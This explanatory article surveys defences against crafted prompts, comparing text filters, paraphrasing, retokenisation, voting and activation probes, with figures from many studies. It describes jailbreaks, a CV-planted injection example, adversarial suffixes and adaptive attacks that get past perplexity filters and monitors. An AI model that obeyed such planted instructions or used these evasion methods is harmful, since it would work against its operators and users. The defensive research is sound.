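# Text filters and activation monitors as defences against crafted prompts

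## Crafted prompts and the two places to inspect them

A large language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Companies train these models to refuse some requests, and businesses that build products on them add their own rules in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. A crafted prompt is an input written, or optimised by computer, to make the model break those rules. Defenders can look for it in two places. Text-side defences inspect or rewrite the text that enters or leaves the model, and activation-side defences read or change its activations, the numbers it computes in between.

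### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adversarial suffixes

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Suppose a bookshop tells its assistant never to reveal the ending of a novel. A customer asks for the murderer's name, and the assistant refuses. The customer then asks for a letter in which the detective's sister congratulates him on the arrest, and the letter contains the name. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), the earliest jailbreaks were much like this, in that people wrote them by hand and framed the request as role-play.

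In a prompt injection the user is innocent, and the attacker has planted instructions in something the model will read. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it for interview. The recruiter wanted an assessment of the CV, and the software may obey the line instead. (Some authors, Bayoumi and colleagues among them, use "prompt injection" for both cases and call the jailbreak its direct form.)

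Both attacks work because the model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any document as a single sequence, with no separate channel for instructions, as Bayoumi and colleagues explain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), comparing the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Developers can train a model to prioritise its proper instructions, or mark the untrusted parts for it, but in the NCSC's view these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

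An adversarial suffix is more a technique than a separate aim. The bookshop's customer asks the forbidden question outright and adds a string that a program has optimised to make a refusal unlikely. Early suffixes, which came from a method called GCG, look like word fragments and stray punctuation, and finding them took a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, studied suffixes of 20 tokens and allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations. They estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers.

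### One prompt on its way through the model

For the recruiter's request, software joins the system prompt, the recruiter's question and the CV into one string, adds markers that show where each turn begins, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector based on the tokens before it, and these vectors are called activations.

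Information flows only forwards along the sequence, so the vector at any word in the CV reflects what comes before that word but nothing after it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) points out that a vector can reflect the whole request only from the request's last token onwards. A few fixed tokens then open the reply. The model uses the final layer's output at the last of these tokens to sample the first token of its answer, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

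Text-side defences act on the prompt before the model reads it or on the answer after the model writes it. Before the model reads the prompt, a perplexity filter can measure how improbable its wording is, a paraphraser can rewrite it, or a trained classifier can label it. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for prompt injection, in which the classifier acts as a gateway and blocked text never reaches the model. Bayoumi and colleagues built a defence that checks the answer by having the model re-read it in a fresh context, without the attacker's text.

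A probe inspects activations in the middle of the model. It is a small classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up used at Google DeepMind in which the probe takes the vectors at one middle layer, turns them into token scores, pools the scores into a single number, and raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold. Pooling by the mean can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless document, while pooling by the maximum can raise a flag because of one odd token. Circuit breakers also act on activations, though they need not flag anything. Developers fine-tune the model beforehand to push the activations behind harmful output away from their usual form, so that generation fails.

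### Three questions for a detector

A detector may check whether the text is unusual, whether the request is harmful, or whether something has diverted the model from its task. These properties can easily occur separately. A test for unusual text can flag a gibberish suffix, but it passes the customer's request for a letter, which is in ordinary English. The line in the CV is also fluent, and it asks for nothing harmful. A hiring manager could type the same sentence in good faith, so it is an attack only because of who wrote it and where it appears.

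Harmless text can also look harmful. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, mentions people asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Shire and Kim trained a simple word-based injection detector, which gave a probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking. The request was meant for defence but used the vocabulary of the attack.

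Mishra and colleagues distinguish the model's internal judgment of whether a request is harmful from its plan to refuse. The two are correlated on ordinary data, so a probe trained to detect harm may have learned the plan to refuse instead. Such a probe can still detect harmful requests better than the model's visible refusals do, because it also detects cases where the model nearly refused. But it cannot catch harmful requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones that require a monitor.

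Whether a prompt diverts a model depends on the model as much as on the text, since the same hidden line may sway one model and not another. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) defined diversion precisely in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. They had a model decide whether to accept a proposed code change, once with an injected instruction to accept it and once without. They counted a case as diverted if the model accepted the change only with the injection. The monitor then had to identify, from the injected run alone, which acceptances the injection had caused.

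### Who can use which defence

Anyone who can intercept the text can filter it. A company that rents a model over the internet can put a classifier in front of it without knowing how the model works inside, and can keep the classifier when it changes supplier. A probe needs the model's activations, so only the developer, or someone running a model whose weights are public, can use one. A probe is also specific to the model whose activations it was trained on. Circuit breakers require even more access, because they change the model's weights.

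In return, a probe adds almost no computation. As Kramár and colleagues note, the model has computed the activations anyway, whereas a second language model that checks every conversation can double the computation if it is as capable as the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe on a model of 27 billion parameters takes well under a million arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters. A cascade uses this difference by screening all traffic with the detector that needs less computation and passing only suspicious cases to the other.

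Many text classifiers are language models with their own activations. They count as text-side defences because they receive only text from the protected model.

### Disguised wording, undisguised meaning?

The main argument for looking at activations is that an attacker can disguise the wording of a request at will, but the model must still understand the request to fulfil it. The real request should therefore appear in the activations before the model answers, and a probe could find it there. Mishra and colleagues break the case for activation monitors into two claims. The first is that a large model's internal representation may be richer than what an ordinary text classifier extracts, and the second is that it contains more information about harm than the model's refusals reveal.

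This is a hypothesis, and a rival hypothesis is that a model can represent the same request in many ways. A probe learns how the model represented the harmful requests in its training examples. The model may represent a reworded request differently, and an attacker can search for wording that leads it to do so. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of 300 that an attacker had adapted.

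Another weakness in the argument is that a model may understand what a request asks for without registering that it is harmful. Karne had 647 harmful requests each written in three versions, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of them when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. Two independent graders judged answers against the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. Evidently the softer versions were not just milder requests, and the model had understood what was wanted. Yet its internal reading of harm fell as the wording softened, by 2.4 standard deviations for the requests that it refused when direct and answered when indirect.

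Monitors built on those activations had the same blind spot. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Karne's three internal monitors missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests. His four text classifiers missed between 153 and 321, so both the best and worst detectors in the comparison were text classifiers.

Mishra and colleagues reached a similar result on reworded prompts across 15 models. In every model, their classifier, trained only on weighted word counts, ranked prompts by harm better than Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads activations at the end of the user's instruction. Activations taken just before the reply did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false alarm rate, but that gain tracked the model's plan to refuse.

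For diversion, the evidence leans slightly the other way. Oldfield and colleagues trained some monitors on a model's original run and others on replays with paraphrased text, altered formatting or an added system prompt. The monitors trained on the original run did best throughout, but they beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The margin was larger where paraphrasing changed what the model did. Because the replays also supplied activations, the experiment measures the value of the original computation, not how well a good text classifier would have done.

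### Attackers who try again

A static attack is fixed before the defence exists, while an adaptive attack is adjusted to the defence it faces. Bayoumi and colleagues measured the difference on 300 harmful behaviours, with an attacker that could submit prompts and read replies. Against their own defence on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts succeeded on 9.7% of behaviours, and an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 45.0%. Most of the rise came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 behaviours, the attacker beat the defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not.

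Testing with fixed prompts can also rank defences wrongly. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, two defences looked nearly equal under the static test, at 8.0% and 7.0%. Under the adaptive test, the figures were 16.3% and 31.3%, so the second defence, which had looked slightly better, was clearly worse.

How well an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and internal states, while one with black-box access can only submit prompts and observe results. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box setting, in which key parts such as the detector stay secret, and propose limiting attackers by the number of model evaluations they can run. A taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, which the OECD lists in its catalogue of AI policy, also classifies attacks by the attacker's access and knowledge. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge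 it is fair to assume an attacker has.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour despite all defences. Shire and Kim instead count how often prompts evade the detector, which is a less strict measure because the model may still refuse a prompt that the detector misses.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. Recall is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so it does not require choosing a threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how a detector will behave in use.

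Suppose 1,000,000 prompts arrive and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 95% recall catches 95. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred marks an attack. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false alarms, and roughly one flag in six marks an attack, assuming recall stays at 95% under the stricter threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system would have refused 0.05% of real traffic to one of Anthropic's models. That figure includes any genuine attacks, but when attacks are this rare it is close to a false positive rate.

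Published results show the same effect. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had a precision (the share of flags that are real) of 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack, but 0.070 when one in a thousand was. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false positive rate alongside AUROC. Kramár and colleagues also weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when setting their thresholds, for the same reason.

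A false positive rate also holds only for the kind of traffic it was measured on. The probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of a general collection of instructions, flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. Such prompts are harder to classify than everyday ones. If all the harmless traffic in the example above were like them, the 10,000 false alarms would become 260,000.

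## Perplexity filters and paraphrasing against gibberish suffixes

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, the method behind the early adversarial suffixes, and showed that suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. By early October three research groups had responded with defences that relied on two weaknesses. The suffixes did not look like anything a person would type, and they usually stopped working when someone changed a few characters.

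Jain and colleagues tried to exploit both weaknesses in a study released that September. They borrowed standard kinds of defence from research on image classifiers. Attackers who knew how those defences worked had beaten most of them, and Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would happen with language models.

### How a perplexity filter works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. A perplexity filter looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and takes the exponential of the average. For a prompt of $t$ tokens, this is

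$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be exactly 20, so it is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between. Fluent English has a low perplexity because each word makes some continuations likely. Word fragments and stray punctuation have a high one because nothing in the earlier text points to them.

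Jain and colleagues passed any prompt for which the average inside the brackets (the logarithm of the perplexity) fell below a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value for any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so by design the filter let all of those requests through when they had no suffix. They relied on the model's own training to refuse plain requests and needed the filter only to catch suffixes that overrode that training.

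A long prompt can hide a suffix from this filter. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The average over all 100 tokens is (80 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67. A threshold of 50 would catch this prompt but pass the ordinary text alone, which has a perplexity of about 20. If the same suffix follows 380 ordinary tokens, the average falls to 3.3 and the perplexity to about 27, so the prompt passes.

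The windowed version avoids this dilution. It cuts the prompt into short windows, scores each one separately, and flags the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. In the example, a window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100 however much ordinary text surrounds it. A window that is half suffix and half ordinary text has an average of 6 and a perplexity of about 400. Jain and colleagues used windows of 10 tokens, so a 20-token suffix always filled at least one of them. But a single odd passage, such as a web address or a formula, can cause the filter to flag a long harmless prompt.

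### Almost every suffix, and too many harmless prompts

Jain and colleagues tested the filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters each. They had optimised the suffixes on two of these, Vicuna and Guanaco, where the attack succeeded on 79% and 96% of harmful requests. It succeeded on 70% with Falcon, 12% with MPT-Chat and 4% with ChatGLM. The whole-prompt filter missed 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter missed none. AdvBench requests are only about a sentence long, so they contain little ordinary text to offset the suffixes' high perplexity. The whole-prompt filter would probably have done worse on suffixes in long documents.

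The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%, averaged over the five models. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. At 8.9%, a million prompts containing 100 attacks would produce about 89,000 false alarms. Jain and colleagues concluded that a service could not simply refuse every flagged prompt. They suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence that still lets the user get an answer, or using the flags to identify users who attack repeatedly.

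A defender can also choose the threshold from harmless traffic. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind for emails containing instructions planted by an attacker, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. One of their attacks produced random-looking strings, much like GCG suffixes. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of these strings on an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Windows of 20 tokens worked best in their data, detecting 81% with no false positives and about 90% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. However, the harmless emails were all spam, and Shi and colleagues warn that prompts containing code, web addresses or mathematics may need a different threshold and window size.

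Even a detection rate of 75% may offer little protection, because an attacker needs only one string that works. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues generated random-token strings and reported the result for the one that did best against the filtered model. It succeeded in 97.8% of test cases, compared with 98.6% for the best string against the same model with no defence. They again set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and they did not optimise the strings against the filter.

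### When the attacker also wants low perplexity

Jain and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who had white-box access, knew about the filter, and searched for suffixes that both jailbroke the model and had low perplexity. As the attacker put more weight on low perplexity, the attack success rate dropped, and it soon fell below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. At the highest weight that still left the attack useful, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter.

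Shorter suffixes were better at both breaking the model and passing the filter. With the same emphasis on low perplexity, ten-token suffixes broke the model 52% of the time on average, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. For 20-token suffixes, the figures were 32% and 17%. If breaking the model and passing the filter were independent, about 17% of the ten-token suffixes would do both, compared with about 5% of the longer ones. The windowed filter still stopped most attacks, but an attacker could gain a good deal by shortening the suffix.

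In image classification, by contrast, an attacker who knows about a detector can usually defeat it. An image has thousands of pixel values that the attacker can adjust by tiny amounts, which leaves plenty of room to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. A suffix has 20 tokens, and the attacker can only swap each one for another. Jain and colleagues cautioned that their result reflected the optimisers available in 2023, which might improve quickly. An attack that already reads as natural text also avoids the conflict between breaking the model and passing the filter.

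### Separating odd prompts from attacks

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) had already reported the problem of false alarms a few days before Jain and colleagues released their study. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, they used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to score about 175,000 harmless prompts and 1,407 prompts that they had generated with GCG in 50 hours on a single GPU. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some whose suffix was still GCG's starting placeholder. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

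Many of those harmless prompts were single words or brief phrases, often with foreign words, code, mathematical symbols or misspellings. In a prompt of two or three tokens, the model has almost no context to predict from, and one rare token dominates the average. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) points out that technical documentation and specialist jargon can also have high perplexity.

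A GCG prompt is never that short, because the suffix follows a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained an ensemble of decision trees to classify prompts by their perplexity and length in tokens. Such a classifier can treat a perplexity of 2,000 as normal for three tokens and suspicious for 40. It can also apply a lower threshold to longer prompts, which partly offsets dilution.

They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives more weight to recall:

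$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

The best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2% on the test set, and the classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, because those were in ordinary language and had ordinary perplexity. Without the handwritten jailbreaks, its score was 99.1%. Given the number of attacks it caught, that score implies at most about one false alarm among some 26,000 harmless test prompts.

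That is a large improvement on flagging 6% to 9% of harmless prompts, but the two studies used different harmless prompts, so their results are not directly comparable. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that they would have preferred data closer to real chatbot conversations. They also ran GCG in its default form, so their result applies to a static attack. An attacker who shortened the suffix or made it more fluent would change both features that the classifier uses.

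### Locating the suffix

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, tried to find out which tokens in a prompt belong to a suffix. Their method compares two explanations for each token. Either the token is ordinary text, in which case a language model gives its probability $p_{0,i}$, or it comes from an attack, in which case every printable token is equally likely and has probability $p_{1,i}$. The method gives token $i$ a label $c_i$, which is 0 for ordinary text and 1 for attack, and chooses the labels that minimise

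$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i} + c_i\log p_{1,i}\big] + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| + \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The first sum measures how badly the labels explain the tokens. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ each time the label changes between adjacent tokens, and the third makes attack labels more or less likely overall. The penalty is there because the tokens of a suffix come in a row, whereas a rare word can appear anywhere in normal text.

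Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20 and $\mu$ to −1 by default. Suppose there are 50,000 printable tokens, so that labelling a token as an attack carries a penalty of log 50,000 − 1, or about 9.8. An unusual surname in the middle of a sentence might have a negative log-probability of 15. Labelling it as an attack would reduce the total penalty by 5.2, but the label would have to change twice, which adds 40, so the surname keeps its ordinary label. In a 20-token suffix with an average negative log-probability of 12, the tokens are on average less surprising than the surname, but labelling them all as an attack reduces the total by about 44. If the suffix ends the prompt, the label changes only once, which adds 20, so the method flags the whole suffix.

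An algorithm can find the best labels in time proportional to the length of the prompt. Hu and colleagues also built a version that estimates the probability that each token belongs to an attack and the probability that the prompt contains one. They used the smallest GPT-2 model, which runs on an ordinary processor with less than a gigabyte of memory.

Both versions correctly classified every prompt in a test of 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without. The version with simple labels also found 98% of the attack tokens, though about one in nine of the tokens it flagged was ordinary. But the harmless prompts were all plain English requests, with none of the code, foreign words or two-word prompts that had caused trouble for Alon and Kamfonas. The test therefore shows that the method can detect GCG suffixes in clean text, but not how many false alarms it would raise on real traffic. Hu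 and colleagues say that the method depends on attacks being improbable and contiguous, and that it may need revision if attackers start generating them differently.

### Why paraphrasing breaks a suffix

A defender can also ask another language model to paraphrase every prompt, without looking for a suffix, and give the protected model only the paraphrase. A paraphrase can preserve the meaning of a request, but the paraphraser usually drops or garbles a GCG suffix, which has no meaning and whose effect depends on an exact sequence of tokens. The protected model then receives the harmful request in plain language and may well refuse it.

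Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as the paraphraser and measured attack success rates on three models.

| Model | No suffix, no defence | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Alpaca | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Paraphrasing brought Vicuna and Guanaco back to about the rates at which they answered the same harmful requests without a suffix. It could do little for Alpaca, which answered 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix. Alpaca's rate dropped slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes recognised that a request was harmful and returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase. The attack therefore also had to get past the paraphraser's safety training.

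Paraphrasing made answers to harmless prompts worse. Performance on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. This may be partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which would be too few for a long, detailed instruction. They recommended paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer rather than a refusal.

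Shi and colleagues found no loss of quality when they paraphrased emails for Gemini to summarise. The average quality score on Gemini 1.5 Flash was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without. Rewording probably harms summaries less than it would harm programming tasks, and they note that their data might not include prompts complicated enough to show a loss. They also point out that paraphrasing always makes the user wait longer, because the paraphraser has to finish before the main model can start. A classifier can run at the same time as the main model, and the service can discard the answer if the classifier flags the prompt.

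### Attacks on the paraphraser

The paraphraser is itself a language model, so an attacker can target it too. Jain and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser and an attacker who had its weights. The attacker got a ten-token adversarial string through the paraphraser with every token intact. This single demonstration showed that the optimisers of 2023 could defeat paraphrasing with white-box access, although they had struggled against the windowed perplexity filter. Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be much harder if the paraphraser and its instructions were secret, and left that case to future work.

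Shi and colleagues later tested attackers who had no access to the weights. The best random-token string got an undefended Gemini 2.0 to leak a user's passport number in 98.6% of test cases. With paraphrasing, it succeeded in 17.6%. When the attacker optimised new strings against the system with paraphrasing, the best one succeeded in only 4.8%, so adapting to the defence made the attack less effective.

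Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can give an optimiser a poor signal while still being vulnerable to strings found in some other way. Because an attacker can still use the old strings, the fair estimate of the risk is the higher of the two figures, 17.6%. Paraphrasing was much weaker against attacks written in natural language. The best of these succeeded in 77.4% of cases without adapting and 95.2% after adapting, and finding it took about 1,080 queries.

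### Breaking up the tokens

Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change, called retokenisation, which alters only how the software splits the text into tokens. "Studying" might normally be a single token, but the software can split it into "study" and "ing". A model can usually still read the text, because misspellings and odd line breaks in its training data also split words in unusual ways, but a suffix that depends on particular tokens may stop working.

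The defence randomly skipped 40% of the merges that normally combine smaller pieces of text into tokens. The attack success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.52 on Vicuna and from 0.95 to 0.52 on Guanaco, but rose slightly on Falcon, from 0.70 to 0.78. Suffixes designed to withstand the defence worked no better on Vicuna or Guanaco than the original ones.

Retokenisation was thus much less effective than paraphrasing, and it also degraded the models. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Vicuna also answered harmful requests that had no suffix more often, with the rate rising from 0.06 to 0.11. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens, and that this training generalises poorly when the same words are split into unfamiliar tokens.

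### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured how fragile GCG suffixes are. Replacing 10% of the characters in each suffix with random ones reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna and Llama-2 to below 1%. A real defender does not know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so the SmoothLLM defence alters the whole prompt. It makes several copies, randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A separate check then decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. If more than half are, the system returns one of the jailbroken answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the safe ones.

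The vote helps because a single altered copy may leave the important part of the suffix untouched. If each copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the probability that the defence succeeds with $N$ copies is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.8, a single copy stops the attack 80% of the time, and a vote over ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time.

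Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama-2. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With two copies, which need only one extra run of the model, they were 13.9% and 3.1%. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with white-box access, which was no stronger than ordinary GCG. The random changes and the vote prevented them from optimising against the defence directly, so they optimised suffixes against a simplified stand-in and transferred them. Given what happened with paraphrasing on Gemini, the failure of one such attack is fairly weak evidence that a better one would also fail.

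Changing characters also lowers accuracy on harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama-2. In response, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed keeping the vote but replacing the character changes with rewrites that preserve meaning, which brings SmoothLLM close to paraphrasing.

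Each copy requires another run of the model, and the survey *SoK* (2025) points out that waiting for several answers can add noticeable delay. Robey and colleagues argue that the computation required still favours the defender, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to stop it. But the attacker can produce a suffix once and reuse it, whereas the defender has to do the extra runs on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless. With ten copies, a service that receives a million prompts has to run its model ten million times.

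Robey and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee of how often the defence will succeed, calculated from the voting formula. It assumes that changing some fixed number of characters in the suffix always defeats the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, say that this rarely holds in practice, and replace it with a probabilistic version based on measured attack success. Both guarantees need the attack to be fragile, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests what happens to such guarantees when an attack relies on meaning and has no fragile suffix. If an attack survives most random changes, voting can work less well than using a single copy. By the voting formula, when each copy defeats the attack only 30% of the time, a vote over ten copies defeats it only 15% of the time.

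## Fluent attacks and what perplexity can still do

The perplexity filters of 2023 caught nearly every GCG suffix, so attackers had good reason to make their prompts readable. Some kept the automated search but restricted it to wording to which a language model assigns high probability. Others used a second language model to rewrite the forbidden request in ordinary prose and try again after processing the target's reply. This rewriting method does not require the target's weights.

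In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), plain harmful requests had perplexities between about 5.6 and 320. Prompts from AutoDAN, an attack designed to be readable, ranged from 12 to 270, while most GCG prompts scored above 6,000. A threshold that passes all the plain requests would also pass all of these AutoDAN prompts.

It was less clear what attackers gave up for this, because researchers had tested the attacks on different models, with different budgets and measures of fluency. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks under the same limit in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

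### Counting pairs of tokens

An N-gram is a run of N tokens. Boreiko and colleagues used runs of two, and counted how often each pair occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code. If $C$ is a count, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

They added one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the corpus would not have a probability of zero. The filter then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

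$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The filter rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose that limit because 99.9% of windows from real text fall below it. About 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of everyday instructions also pass.

The limit is permissive. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100, and an unseen pair, one that never occurs in the corpus, 1 in a billion. A window of ordinary pairs then has a perplexity of 100, and each unseen pair that replaces an ordinary one multiplies the perplexity by ten. Two unseen pairs raise it to 10,000, which is within the limit, but three raise it to 100,000, which is over.

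Counting pairs is a crude way to model language, but it separated attacks from real text better than counting longer runs did, because many of the longer runs in any new text are missing from the corpus. The filter is a lookup table, so it needs no GPU, applies the same standard whichever model it protects, and lets a developer see exactly which pairs caused a rejection.

### What the limit costs an attacker

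Boreiko and colleagues tested the attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models of about 1 to 13 billion parameters, all with a system prompt that stressed safety. They first ran the original attacks against the filter, then adapted each attack to keep only text that would pass it. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Fixed attack, with filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
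|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

PRS, the strongest attack in the comparison, does not need the model's weights. Adapting it to the filter restored nearly all of its success, although the filter seemed to stop the unadapted version completely. AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST are designed to produce fairly fluent text, so the filter hardly affected them, but they were much weaker to begin with. In this benchmark, an attacker did better by removing the rarest pairs from a gibberish attack than by starting with a readable one.

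The filter's effect varied between models. On Llama-2-7B, adapting to the filter reduced the success rate of PRS from 82% to 63% and that of GCG from 36% to 24%. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the PRS success rate fell only from 97% to 96%. PRS succeeded least often on Gemma-7B, at 46% without the filter and 45% with it, so the filter added almost nothing to that model's resistance.

Boreiko and colleagues also measured how much computation PRS used against Llama-2-7B on 50 of the requests. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 90% of them and took a median of $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. With the pair-counting filter, the success rate fell to 62% and the median rose to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$. They then adapted PRS to a windowed filter based on Llama-2's own perplexity, much like the one Jain and colleagues had tested. The success rate was again 62%, but the median was $2.3 \times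 10^{17}$, nearly seven times the figure without a filter, because the attacker had to account for Llama-2's perplexity during the search.

On a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second, those medians correspond to about six, nine and 39 minutes. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation makes a filter look stronger than it is, because a researcher with a fixed budget may give up before finding attacks that exist. Their result reverses the 2023 finding that adapted suffixes rarely passed a windowed filter.

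The adapted suffixes are still far from readable. On Llama-2-7B, the median perplexity of PRS suffixes, measured by pair counts, fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the pair-count filter's limit. Measured with Llama-2, the median was still 56,338, well above the limit of 5,000 for the filter based on that model. Suffixes adapted to the pair-count filter would therefore probably be caught by the Llama-2 filter, and an attacker has to adapt to whichever filter is in use.

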